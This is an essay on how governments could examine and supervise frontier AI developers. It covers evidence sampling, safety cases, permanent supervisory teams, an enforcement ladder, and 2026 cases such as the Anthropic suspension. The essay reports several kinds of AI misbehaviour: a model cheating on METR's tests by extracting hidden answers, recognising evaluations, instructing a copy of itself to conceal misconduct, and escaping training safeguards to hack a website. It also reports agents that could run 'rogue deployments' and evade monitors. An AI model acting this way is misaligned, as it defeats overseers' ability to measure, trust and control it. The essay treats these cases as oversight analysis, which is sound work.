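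The next step is to sample the evidence. If the developer reports that a model failed 2,000 attempts at a dangerous task, the examiner can pick some records at random and check that each attempt really failed. If the developer has marked one record in 20 wrongly, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The examiner should choose the sample, because a developer would naturally pick its tidiest records.

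The examiner then repeats the tests that the conclusion depends on. There may be only two or three, even if the developer has run hundreds. For example, if the developer considers the model safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help, the examiner should repeat the test of that ability with different instructions and more computing power, and can skip most of the others.

Finally, the examiner investigates discrepancies in depth. For example, a repeated test might give a much higher score than the developer's, or two engineers might give different accounts of the same incident. This is the most expensive step, so the examiner uses the earlier ones to decide where it is worth the money.

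The danger of this order is that a busy examiner will stop after the first step, much as HBOS's supervisors did. The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011, after the financial crisis, partly so that staff would look at how a bank made its money as well as at its controls. An AI regulator should therefore repeat at least one decisive test in every full review, even if the developer's procedures look excellent.

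### What to ask for

Each kind of evidence about a frontier model has a blind spot, and an examiner needs several kinds because the blind spots differ.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | What the model managed to do under stated conditions | What it could do with better tools, more attempts or more computing power |
| Reasoning records | How the model arrived at an action, including plans to cheat | That the model had no aims it left out of the record |
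| Usage logs | What people and AI agents did with the model in practice | What nobody has tried yet, or what the developer did not log |
| Versions without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals | How hard it is to get past them |
| Incident records | Which failures have happened, and how quickly staff noticed | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Staff interviews | Doubts, shortcuts and disagreements that never reached a document | Whether a sincere employee is right |

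A model's reasoning records, also known as its chain of thought, are the text it writes while working on a problem. They are most useful if the developer has not penalized the model in training for writing down bad intentions, since penalties could teach it to leave them out. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts it as a good sign that OpenAI refrained from this. An examiner should ask the developer about such penalties before reading any records, because the answer affects how far to trust them.

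Usage logs contain private conversations, so the developer should remove customers' identities before sharing the logs. Logs of the developer's own use raise fewer privacy problems and matter more for internal deployment. They can show which agents have access to the company's code, how long they run without a person checking on them, and what they do when a restriction blocks them.

Interviews work best when the examiner asks several people the same question separately. Bank supervisors do this because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. If an AI developer's managers say that anyone can halt a training run, the examiner could also ask the engineers on the night shift how they would do it. A written procedure for halting a run is of very little use if those engineers don't know how to carry it out.

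Requests for a developer's training methods are harder to justify, because those methods are among its most valuable secrets and an examiner can usually judge a model without them. Asking for everything also takes more time, because examiners have to read every document they request.

### Why test results are uncertain

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how little a single score can mean. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A long horizon would suggest that a model could do large parts of AI research by itself.

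The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
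|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | — |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first estimate implies that the model can do about a day and a half of a person's work, and the second implies nearly seven weeks. None of the three is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model solves problems in the permitted way, but it leaves out the ability to break into a test, which matters for safety. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

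METR's tasks also have a ceiling. A model that completes nearly all of them would get much the same score whether its horizon was slightly above the longest tasks or far above them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol exceed that limit, as does much of the interval around the third. A regulator that relied on such a test could no longer tell models apart just as they became more dangerous, so it needs to start building harder tasks well before the best models reach the ceiling.

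Scores also depend on how much the tester spends on computing power, because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. A foreign government, or criminals with stolen computing power, might use much more than the examiner did. The examiner should therefore test at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the largest.

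A model that recognises a test is a harder problem, because it may behave better than it would in real use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. Suppose an examiner gives a model 300 chances to sabotage some code and it never does. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work, the examiner can be fairly confident that it sabotages less than 1% of such tasks, since a 1% rate would produce a clean record only about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Now suppose that the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 trials show how it behaves in real work, and a sabotage rate of nearly 10% there would produce the same clean record just as often. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence of how often it would sabotage real work.

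Examiners can't measure exactly how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, since its output may not show it. They can search the reasoning records for remarks about being tested, build tests from ordinary tasks in the developer's logs, and compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in internal use. If the conduct differs greatly, examiners would have reason to distrust every reassuring test result.

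METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, but was somewhat reassured that it did so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning has some merit, but a regulator can't use it as a general rule. If both bad and good conduct count as reassuring, no result could count against the developer. An examiner has to say beforehand which observations would raise concern, and a sudden fall in misbehaviour should count as reassuring only if the developer can explain what caused it.

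### Wording a conclusion

METR published all three estimates and stated that none was a robust measurement, but it still reached a judgement based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

This is a good way to report an uncertain result, because readers can see that the conclusion does not come from the headline measurement and is weaker for relying partly on evidence from the company under examination. METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

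A regulator's conclusion has to support a decision, so it should go a little further. It should name the version tested, the access and computing budget, the range of results, the reasons for the overall judgement, and the evidence that would change it. With METR's evidence, an examiner might write:

> We tested the final model and a version without safeguards. Our estimates of the model's time horizon run from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how we count cheating, so we can't give a reliable upper limit. We think it unlikely that the model can automate AI research by itself. This judgement rests mainly on scores that the developer supplied and we have not reproduced. We will review the judgement if the model still completes the longest tasks after we close the loopholes.

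The examiner should avoid averaging the three estimates, because the result would be precise but meaningless. When the team reports that it found no sign that the model can do something, the examiner should add how hard the team looked. That finding may be true after an afternoon's testing, but an official who has to decide on a release will often take it to mean that the model can't do it.

Officials can act on such cautious wording by asking for more tests, limiting the release, or accepting the uncertainty and saying why. Some will find it too weak, but a confident sentence based on weak evidence would only hide the decision about who should bear the risk.

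### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer has to explain what its test results prove, so examiners can challenge that explanation instead of having to work one out themselves. Britain already requires safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

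A developer might claim, for example, that its agents can't attack outside computers during training, and could cite three barriers: restrictions on internet access, a program that watches the agents, and staff who can stop the run. An examiner would have good reason to test this claim closely. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

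The examiner can begin with the main claim, which may not cover the whole danger. For example, a claim about training does not cover the tests a developer runs afterwards, and several of the 2026 attacks happened during tests. Each smaller claim also rests on assumptions, such as the restrictions being configured correctly, and the examiner should ask who checked these assumptions and when.

Claims that look strong together may depend on the same thing. Suppose each of the three barriers fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in 1,000 attempts. But if a single trick defeats all of them in one attempt out of 20, they fail together about 50 times as often, even though each barrier still fails only one time in ten. This could easily happen if the program watching the agents is another copy of the same model. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which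 the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct.

Critics inside the developer are another good source of objections. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, an internal team's draft critical review, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. A regulator should always ask for internal criticism, and if there is none, either the developer's argument is unusually good or nobody has tried to find flaws in it.

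Finally, examiners can test the safety case in practice, which can refute it much faster than debating its wording. They could ask a team to attempt an escape in a harmless drill, or have the developer disable one barrier and see whether the other two still hold.

Safety cases appeal to an agency with few staff mainly because they move work from the regulator to the developer. The developer has to collect, explain and update the evidence, and any gap counts against the developer rather than being left for the examiner to fill. A safety case also stops being valid when one of its assumptions stops being true, so a developer that gives its agents new tools has to rewrite the argument before relying on it again. Regulators could require a safety case before internal deployment as well as before release.

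Relying on a developer's written argument has limits. A company with hundreds of researchers can write a document so persuasive that a small agency cannot find its flaws. The company also chooses the evidence, so the examiner still needs enough skill to notice what is missing. Requiring a short main argument and a list of ways it could be wrong would help more than letting the developer submit 500 pages.

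It is also unclear how long developers will be able to write good safety cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence about dangerous AI agents into means, motive and opportunity. A developer can argue that its agents are unable to do serious harm, that they would not try, or that its safeguards would stop them. In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concentrated on ability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. The argument from inability gets weaker as models become more capable, and it is hardest to check once the available tests can no longer measure a model's full ability. Developers will then have to rely on motive, which a model can disguise if it recognises that it is being tested, or on safeguards, which agents repeatedly got past in 2026.

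### A permanent team for each developer

Wills argues for supervision that gives officials access to a developer and discretion in how they use that access. Officials with these powers could still examine the developer only when a release is due. Under dedicated continuous supervision, a permanent team follows one developer all year.

Continuous monitoring has three layers. The lightest is automatic. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, uses software to search reports of American securities trades for signs of manipulation, and an AI regulator could receive alerts from the system a developer uses to watch its own agents. The next layer is regular reports and meetings, through which the team would learn which models the company is using and what its staff are worried about. The most intensive is an occasional close examination of one subject. The regulator needs people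 for the second and third layers because automatic monitoring can only find problems that someone has thought to define.

Supporters think this expense is justified because firms can prepare for a standard report more easily than for an official who may ask about anything. They add that a complicated company takes a long time to understand, and each new review team would have to start again. Conditions can also deteriorate between scheduled examinations, as they did at Northern Rock. Regulators supervise nuclear plants and the largest banks this way because failures there can do extreme damage and there are few enough of them to watch closely, and both conditions currently apply to frontier developers.

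The comparison with nuclear power and banking does not prove that the method works. Those two industries may have unusually close supervision because their disasters frightened voters, and other dangerous industries manage without it. They also have accepted measures of risk, which frontier AI lacks. This lack seems to make flexible supervision more necessary, as supporters argue, because officials can change their questions as they learn. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the supervisors are doing a good job.

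The strongest reason for the permanent team is that developers can use models internally before releasing them, and a review tied to release comes too late to catch this. In early 2026 METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without waiting for their release, and studied how each company used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that these companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one that would be hard to shut down, though it expected this to become more plausible within months.

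A release review can't settle whether a model behaves well or has merely learned to evade its monitors, even when it covers the same model. To find out, an examiner needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR considers this impossible in a traditional evaluation before release. A permanent team could follow the monitoring records over time and notice if reports of misconduct stopped soon after a change in training.

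METR's assessment also shows why the team needs legal powers. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it and could redact confidential information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to its main conclusions, and objected to relatively few redactions, partly because it depends on good relations with developers. An official with a right to the information has less need to bargain for it. But a permanent team also needs a good working relationship with the company, which is one reason to rotate the team's members.

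Even a large team will depend on the developer to sort company information, and the team can't overhear private conversations. Random checks make it riskier for the developer to hide things, but the developer could still do so. The team would also have to share its work with the specialists who run horizontal examinations.

The New York Fed's staffing gives the easiest basis for estimating the cost. In 2014 each of the largest firms it supervised had a team of between eight and 21 people, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. The average was 12, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, or about 21 people per firm. Supervising five AI developers at that level would take 105 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $31.5 million, or $6.3 million per developer. That is slightly more than 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold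 in California's law, and far less for the biggest developers. The pay figure is a guess, and people who can examine a frontier model may cost two or three times as much. Computing power for tests would be an additional cost.

Supervisory staffs also tend to grow. The economists Lucca and Townsend put the Federal Reserve's at about 4,500 people in 2015, roughly 50% more than before the financial crisis and about a fifth of its workforce. If 20 companies reached the AI frontier, permanent teams of the same size would require 420 people, and a government might assign them only to the few most dangerous companies. Supervising five developers, though, would cost little compared with the billion-dollar harms that state laws are trying to prevent. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle than the cost.

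### What public testing bodies have now

Britain has the strongest public testing body for which figures are available. Its AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, AFP reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting talented people despite paying less than industry.

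The American centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has far fewer resources. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for 33 people, or about one and a half permanent teams, with nothing left for computing power. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

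New York is instead setting up a centre at Binghamton University. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 scientists will contribute to it, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private bodies. But the centre can study only what developers disclose publicly, so it could check a published claim about a released model but could not examine a model that a developer was using in secret.

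| Body | People | Money and computing power | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026; priority use of public computing facilities | Before release, by voluntary agreement |
| EU AI Office | — | — | A legal right to documents and to evaluate models, mainly once they are on the market |
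| US centre (CAISSI) | — | $10 million a year | Before release, by voluntary agreement |
| New York centre | More than 80 contributing scientists | Use of Empire AI's computers | What developers disclose publicly |

A dash marks a detail that this comparison does not specify. The table shows that technical skill and legal power are in different institutions. The British institute has about as many technical staff as five permanent teams would need, although they also do research and build tools for others, but it can't compel a developer to show it anything. The EU AI Office has that power, but needs comparable testers and computers to use it well.

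Britain's access to new models depends on a voluntary arrangement, which proved fragile in September when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that this would continue, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would strengthen the institute's position on releases, but a developer could still decline to sell there, and the condition would not cover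 a model that an American company used only internally.

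## Acting on what is found: advice, orders and suspensions

When examiners find a fault in a model or in how a developer works, officials have to decide how hard to press the developer to fix it. Developers can ignore officials who respond mildly to everything, but engineers will stop reporting slips if officials treat every one as an offence.

### Cooperating first and escalating later

Scholars and regulators long debated whether persuasion or punishment works better. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that a regulator needs both. It should cooperate with a firm at first, punish the firm if it takes advantage of that cooperation, and cooperate again once the firm complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. John Scholz applied it to regulation in 1984, treating the relationship between regulator and firm as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both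 players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat.

The following invented numbers show what a firm might earn from one encounter, in millions of dollars.

| | Regulator trusts the firm | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm cuts corners | 5 | 1 |

If the firm and the regulator deal with each other only once, the firm earns more by cutting corners, whatever the regulator does. The firm will cheat every time if the regulator always trusts it, and it gets no reward for complying if the regulator is always strict.

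Now suppose they meet ten times and the regulator plays tit-for-tat, trusting the firm at first and then copying the firm's previous move. A firm that always complies earns 30. A firm that always cuts corners earns 5 once and then 1 nine times, or 14 in total, and a firm that alternates, cutting corners first, earns 25. The firm is as selfish as before, but always complying now earns it the most of the three strategies.

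The firm could still gain by cheating in the tenth encounter if it knew it was the last, because the regulator would have no chance to respond. So the argument depends on the firm expecting more encounters. If each encounter has a probability *w* of being followed by another, a firm that always complies earns 3/(1 − *w*) on average, one that always cheats earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), and one that alternates earns 5/(1 − *w*²). With these payoffs, complying is the best plan when *w* is above two-thirds. For a developer that releases a model every month or two, *w* should easily exceed that.

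Braithwaite reached the same strategy through interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that managers often wanted to do the right thing as well as make money, and that inspectors who treated them as crooks could destroy this goodwill. Friendly inspectors also learned more. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside and describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, so that the inspector could insist that the company fix it. Safety staff at an AI developer might use a regulator in the same way.

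Regulators can't rely on goodwill alone. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the cheats.

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base because officials use it most. Above it come warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The steps in between matter because a regulator whose only power is drastic can hardly ever use it. For example, a broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air will let most offences pass, and the station knows this. The steps also discourage stalling. A firm can often save money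 by dragging out negotiations over a repair, but not if delay brings heavier penalties and more frequent inspections.

They also argue that a severe last resort makes cooperation with milder measures more likely. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including the central bank, which could take over other banks. But the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others, and an agency may leave a power unused because it is too deferential to those it regulates. Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* page lists later research supporting the theory, including a 2016 review of studies on deterring corporate crime, though he is not a neutral judge of it.

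### Where tit-for-tat can fail

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. Frontier developers deal with officials far more often, through meetings, drills and repair deadlines as well as releases. But a developer has little reason to care about its next review if it is close to bankruptcy, or if it expects a single model to make it so powerful that later penalties won't matter. Officials should watch for both situations and rely less on trust when they see them.

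A more serious problem is that tit-for-tat lets a firm cheat once before the regulator responds. In a nursing home, that may mean some weeks of poor care. If a developer's first lapse lets a thief steal a dangerous model, tougher enforcement afterwards will not recover it. The regulator can reduce this danger by basing its first response on the possible harm as well as the firm's conduct. It might then order a suspension over a dangerous fault even if the developer is cooperative, and send only a letter about late paperwork even if the developer is rude. Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to have the power to physically stop a firm, since fines do not deter managers who act irrationally.

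Firms can also pretend to cooperate. A developer might answer every email within the hour but leave the fault unrepaired, so officials have to judge it by results. Suppose, with the same invented payoffs, that a firm cheats whenever the regulator trusts it and complies whenever the regulator is strict, and let *d* be the chance that officials notice each time it cheats. Over many encounters, the firm earns an average of 5/(1 + *d*) per encounter. This exceeds the 3 it would earn by complying honestly, unless officials notice cheating at least two times in three. Tit-for-tat therefore needs good examinations, with random samples and repeated tests.

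*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that tit-for-tat works when a regulator has the standing and capacity to bring the law into line with what the people it regulates think is right. Otherwise, they may see a tougher response as bullying and resist it. This is a good reason to publish the grounds for escalation before using them.

### A ladder of responses for a frontier developer

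The pyramid needs some changes for frontier AI because officials may want to limit who can use a model instead of punishing its developer. The ladder below is one possible design.

| Response | Evidence required | Who decides | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | A reasonable concern | Any member of the supervisory team | It can decline the advice and give its reasons |
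| Written finding with a due date | A specific defect, confirmed by a second examiner | The team's leader | A senior official outside the team reviews the finding within two weeks |
| Conditions on release | Test results or records that show a serious risk, and a reason to expect the condition to reduce it | The head of supervision | Internal review within a week, then a court |
| Restricted release | Credible evidence that wide access could cause severe harm and that limited access would be much safer | A panel of senior officials | An independent tribunal hears the case within a week |
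| Suspension | Strong evidence of severe harm that milder measures would not prevent, or reasonable grounds in an emergency | The head of the agency | A court, immediately |
| Penalty | Proof that the developer broke a legal duty | A panel that took no part in the examination | Full appeal to a court before payment |

A response that burdens the developer more requires more evidence and a decision by more senior or detached people. Advice should stay quick and easy to give, because a team that needed permission for every suggestion would stop making them. The team should still keep a note of its advice, or a developer could later claim that nobody had warned it.

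A written finding should state the defect, the result officials want, the deadline, and what will happen if the developer misses it. For example, suppose that a developer's staff miss four out of ten simulated escapes by AI agents. The finding could give the developer 30 days to get that down to one in ten. If it fails a new drill on day 30, officials could require a person to watch every long run by its agents, as a condition of its next release. If the developer still made no progress, they could limit that release to a few partners. Once the developer passes the drill, officials should lift the restrictions within days, so that developers have a reason to comply quickly.

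Penalties come last in the table, but a regulator can impose a penalty without a suspension, or a suspension without a penalty. A penalty punishes past conduct, while a suspension protects people from a danger even if the developer has done nothing wrong. A developer that hides an incident may deserve a large fine, perhaps set as a share of turnover as in the EU, even if its model is safe. One that honestly reports a frightening new ability might have to suspend the model without being fined.

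### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, reports that SVB had invested much of a surge in deposits in long-term securities while interest rates were low. Those securities lost value when rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

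The bank's supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision that April. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers and board for a "textbook case of mismanagement", but he also wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* reports that SVB had 31 open findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's count left out four more about consumer compliance. As problems built up, supervisors still rated the bank's management "satisfactory" and its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash, "strong". A banker who received these ratings alongside a long list of defects could reasonably conclude that the defects were not urgent.

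The Federal Reserve sorts its findings by urgency. A bank should correct a "matter requiring attention" over a reasonable period, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" sooner. In a May 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve told SVB that its board's oversight fell short of expectations, and that examiners "may" raise an ordinary matter to an immediate one if a bank does not deal with it in time. This left escalation to the examiners' discretion, and it was easier to put off. SVB failed a little over nine months after the letter, a period in which a frontier developer could replace its best model several times.

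Barr's review partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards, as BankRegBlog noted in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) offers a rival explanation, comparing the examiners to management consultants. It argues that tougher supervision alone would not have helped, and that examiners should have directed their attention and their already considerable powers to the core risks that sank the bank. The bank's open supervisory findings give this view some support. On 31 January 2023, less than six weeks before the failure, supervisors told the bank to give immediate attention to how it managed the risks from outside companies.

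Both explanations seem partly right, so an AI regulator could automatically escalate only its most serious findings. Escalating all 31 of SVB's findings would have given the bank too much work, much of it on minor defects. The AI regulator would instead mark the two or three findings at each developer that could lead to severe harm. If the developer missed the due date for one of these, the regulator would automatically move to the next response on the ladder unless a senior official signed a written reason to wait.

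### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the American government acted within days on a problem with an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

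Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem. White House officials asked the National Security Agency to help review it, and the agency thought that someone could strip away the model's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic imposing export controls. The company could no longer give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including some of its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

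Sources give different lengths for the suspension because they count different things. Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive* (2026) records that the order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after a government approval on 26 June.

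Officials gave several reasons for the order. A senior official accused Anthropic of not taking requests to fix the problem seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The report adds that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Another official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

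Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including competitors', could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

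Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, which they said had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls depend on physical checkpoints, which software does not pass through. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The Commerce Department often sends private letters restricting particular exports, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

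Outsiders can't settle the technical dispute, because neither side has published enough evidence. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". Officials still had good reason to move fast, because they had a warning from a major technology company and support from their own experts, and the model was already in wide use. If the warning had been right, delay would have given attackers more time to use a powerful tool.

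The government's next steps are harder to defend. It did not publish what Anthropic had to do to end the suspension, and Kessler said that such a letter did not need the review by other departments that an ordinary export licence gets. The order was also a poor fit for the problem. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. An order to send all hacking-related requests to the older model might have dealt with most of the danger on the first day, while letting everybody else continue working.

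The episode also shows the problem with an enforcement pyramid that has no steps between persuasion and the harshest sanctions. Officials went from telephone calls to a near-total suspension within about a day. Export controls are powerful, but they were not designed for setting conditions on a model's safeguards. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the president's executive order. That threat may well make developers more cooperative, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. But if developers don't know what would trigger it, they may try to please officials instead of making their models safer. The R Street Institute, quoted by TechCentral, warned that the government could use the power against any company that "becomes inconvenient".

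### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of a model. On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government requested this. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials would approve customers case by case, and that they wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model.

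The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, Axios reported. By 8 July the government had lifted the restrictions. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI planned the full release for the next day, 13 days after the limited one.

This was a much better response than a suspension. Some customers could use the model during the tests, nobody lost a service they already relied on, and the restriction ended soon after the testing. But like the order to Anthropic, it had no published criteria. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but also said that it would have preferred another kind of release and that the government had not finalised its standards. Officials had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier,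 so OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse.

### The dispute over the secret framework

The voluntary review framework that the White House finished in August was supposed to replace such improvisation, but officials kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covering a model are classified. The framework itself is not classified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the government to publish the framework, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

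Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes four criteria for distinguishing a proper governance process from one in which officials do as they like: published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and accountability.

| De Mooy's standard | What it would require | What outsiders knew by mid-October 2026 |
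|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | A developer can predict, before it finishes training a model, whether officials will review it | The thresholds are classified |
| Bounded timelines | A maximum length, with release as the default when time runs out | Up to 30 days of access, with no public rule on extensions or expiry |
| Legible outcomes | One of five possible decisions, with written reasons | No published list of decisions |
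| Accountability | An appeal to another authority, and yearly public figures on reviews | No published appeal process or figures |

Her five decisions are to allow the release, allow it with conditions, limit it, delay it for a fixed time while officials gather evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. These fit the ladder well, but her rule that a model goes ahead when time runs out suits only releases the developer can reverse.

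Security is a serious argument for some of the secrecy. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model to do well on a published test, or to score just below the level that triggers a review. The test questions, and probably the exact scores, should therefore stay secret.

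That argument does not justify hiding the rest. A hostile government would learn nothing useful from how long a review takes, how to appeal or how many models officials examined last year. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have for decades set public technical limits, such as the strength of encryption, while the methods of assessment have stayed classified. An AI regulator could publish a simple screen based on computing power and broad types of ability, then run secret tests on every model that meets it. Officials would still need the power to review a smaller model if there was evidence that it was dangerous.

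### Emergency orders

Published criteria and careful appeals take time that officials may not have. If an AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers, officials should not have to wait for a tribunal to meet. In an emergency, they should act first and give reasons soon afterwards, and the order should lapse automatically unless somebody independent confirms it.

An invented example shows why a suspension order should be quick to impose and quick to lift. Suppose a report of a dangerous jailbreak has a 10% chance of being right, a real jailbreak would cause an average of $500 million of harm a day, and suspending the model costs society $20 million a day. The suspension prevents $50 million of expected harm a day, so officials should impose it at once. If three days of testing cut the chance to 2%, the suspension prevents only $10 million a day, so they should lift it. The break-even chance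 is 4%. Lifting the order would not mean that imposing it was a mistake, because the evidence changed.

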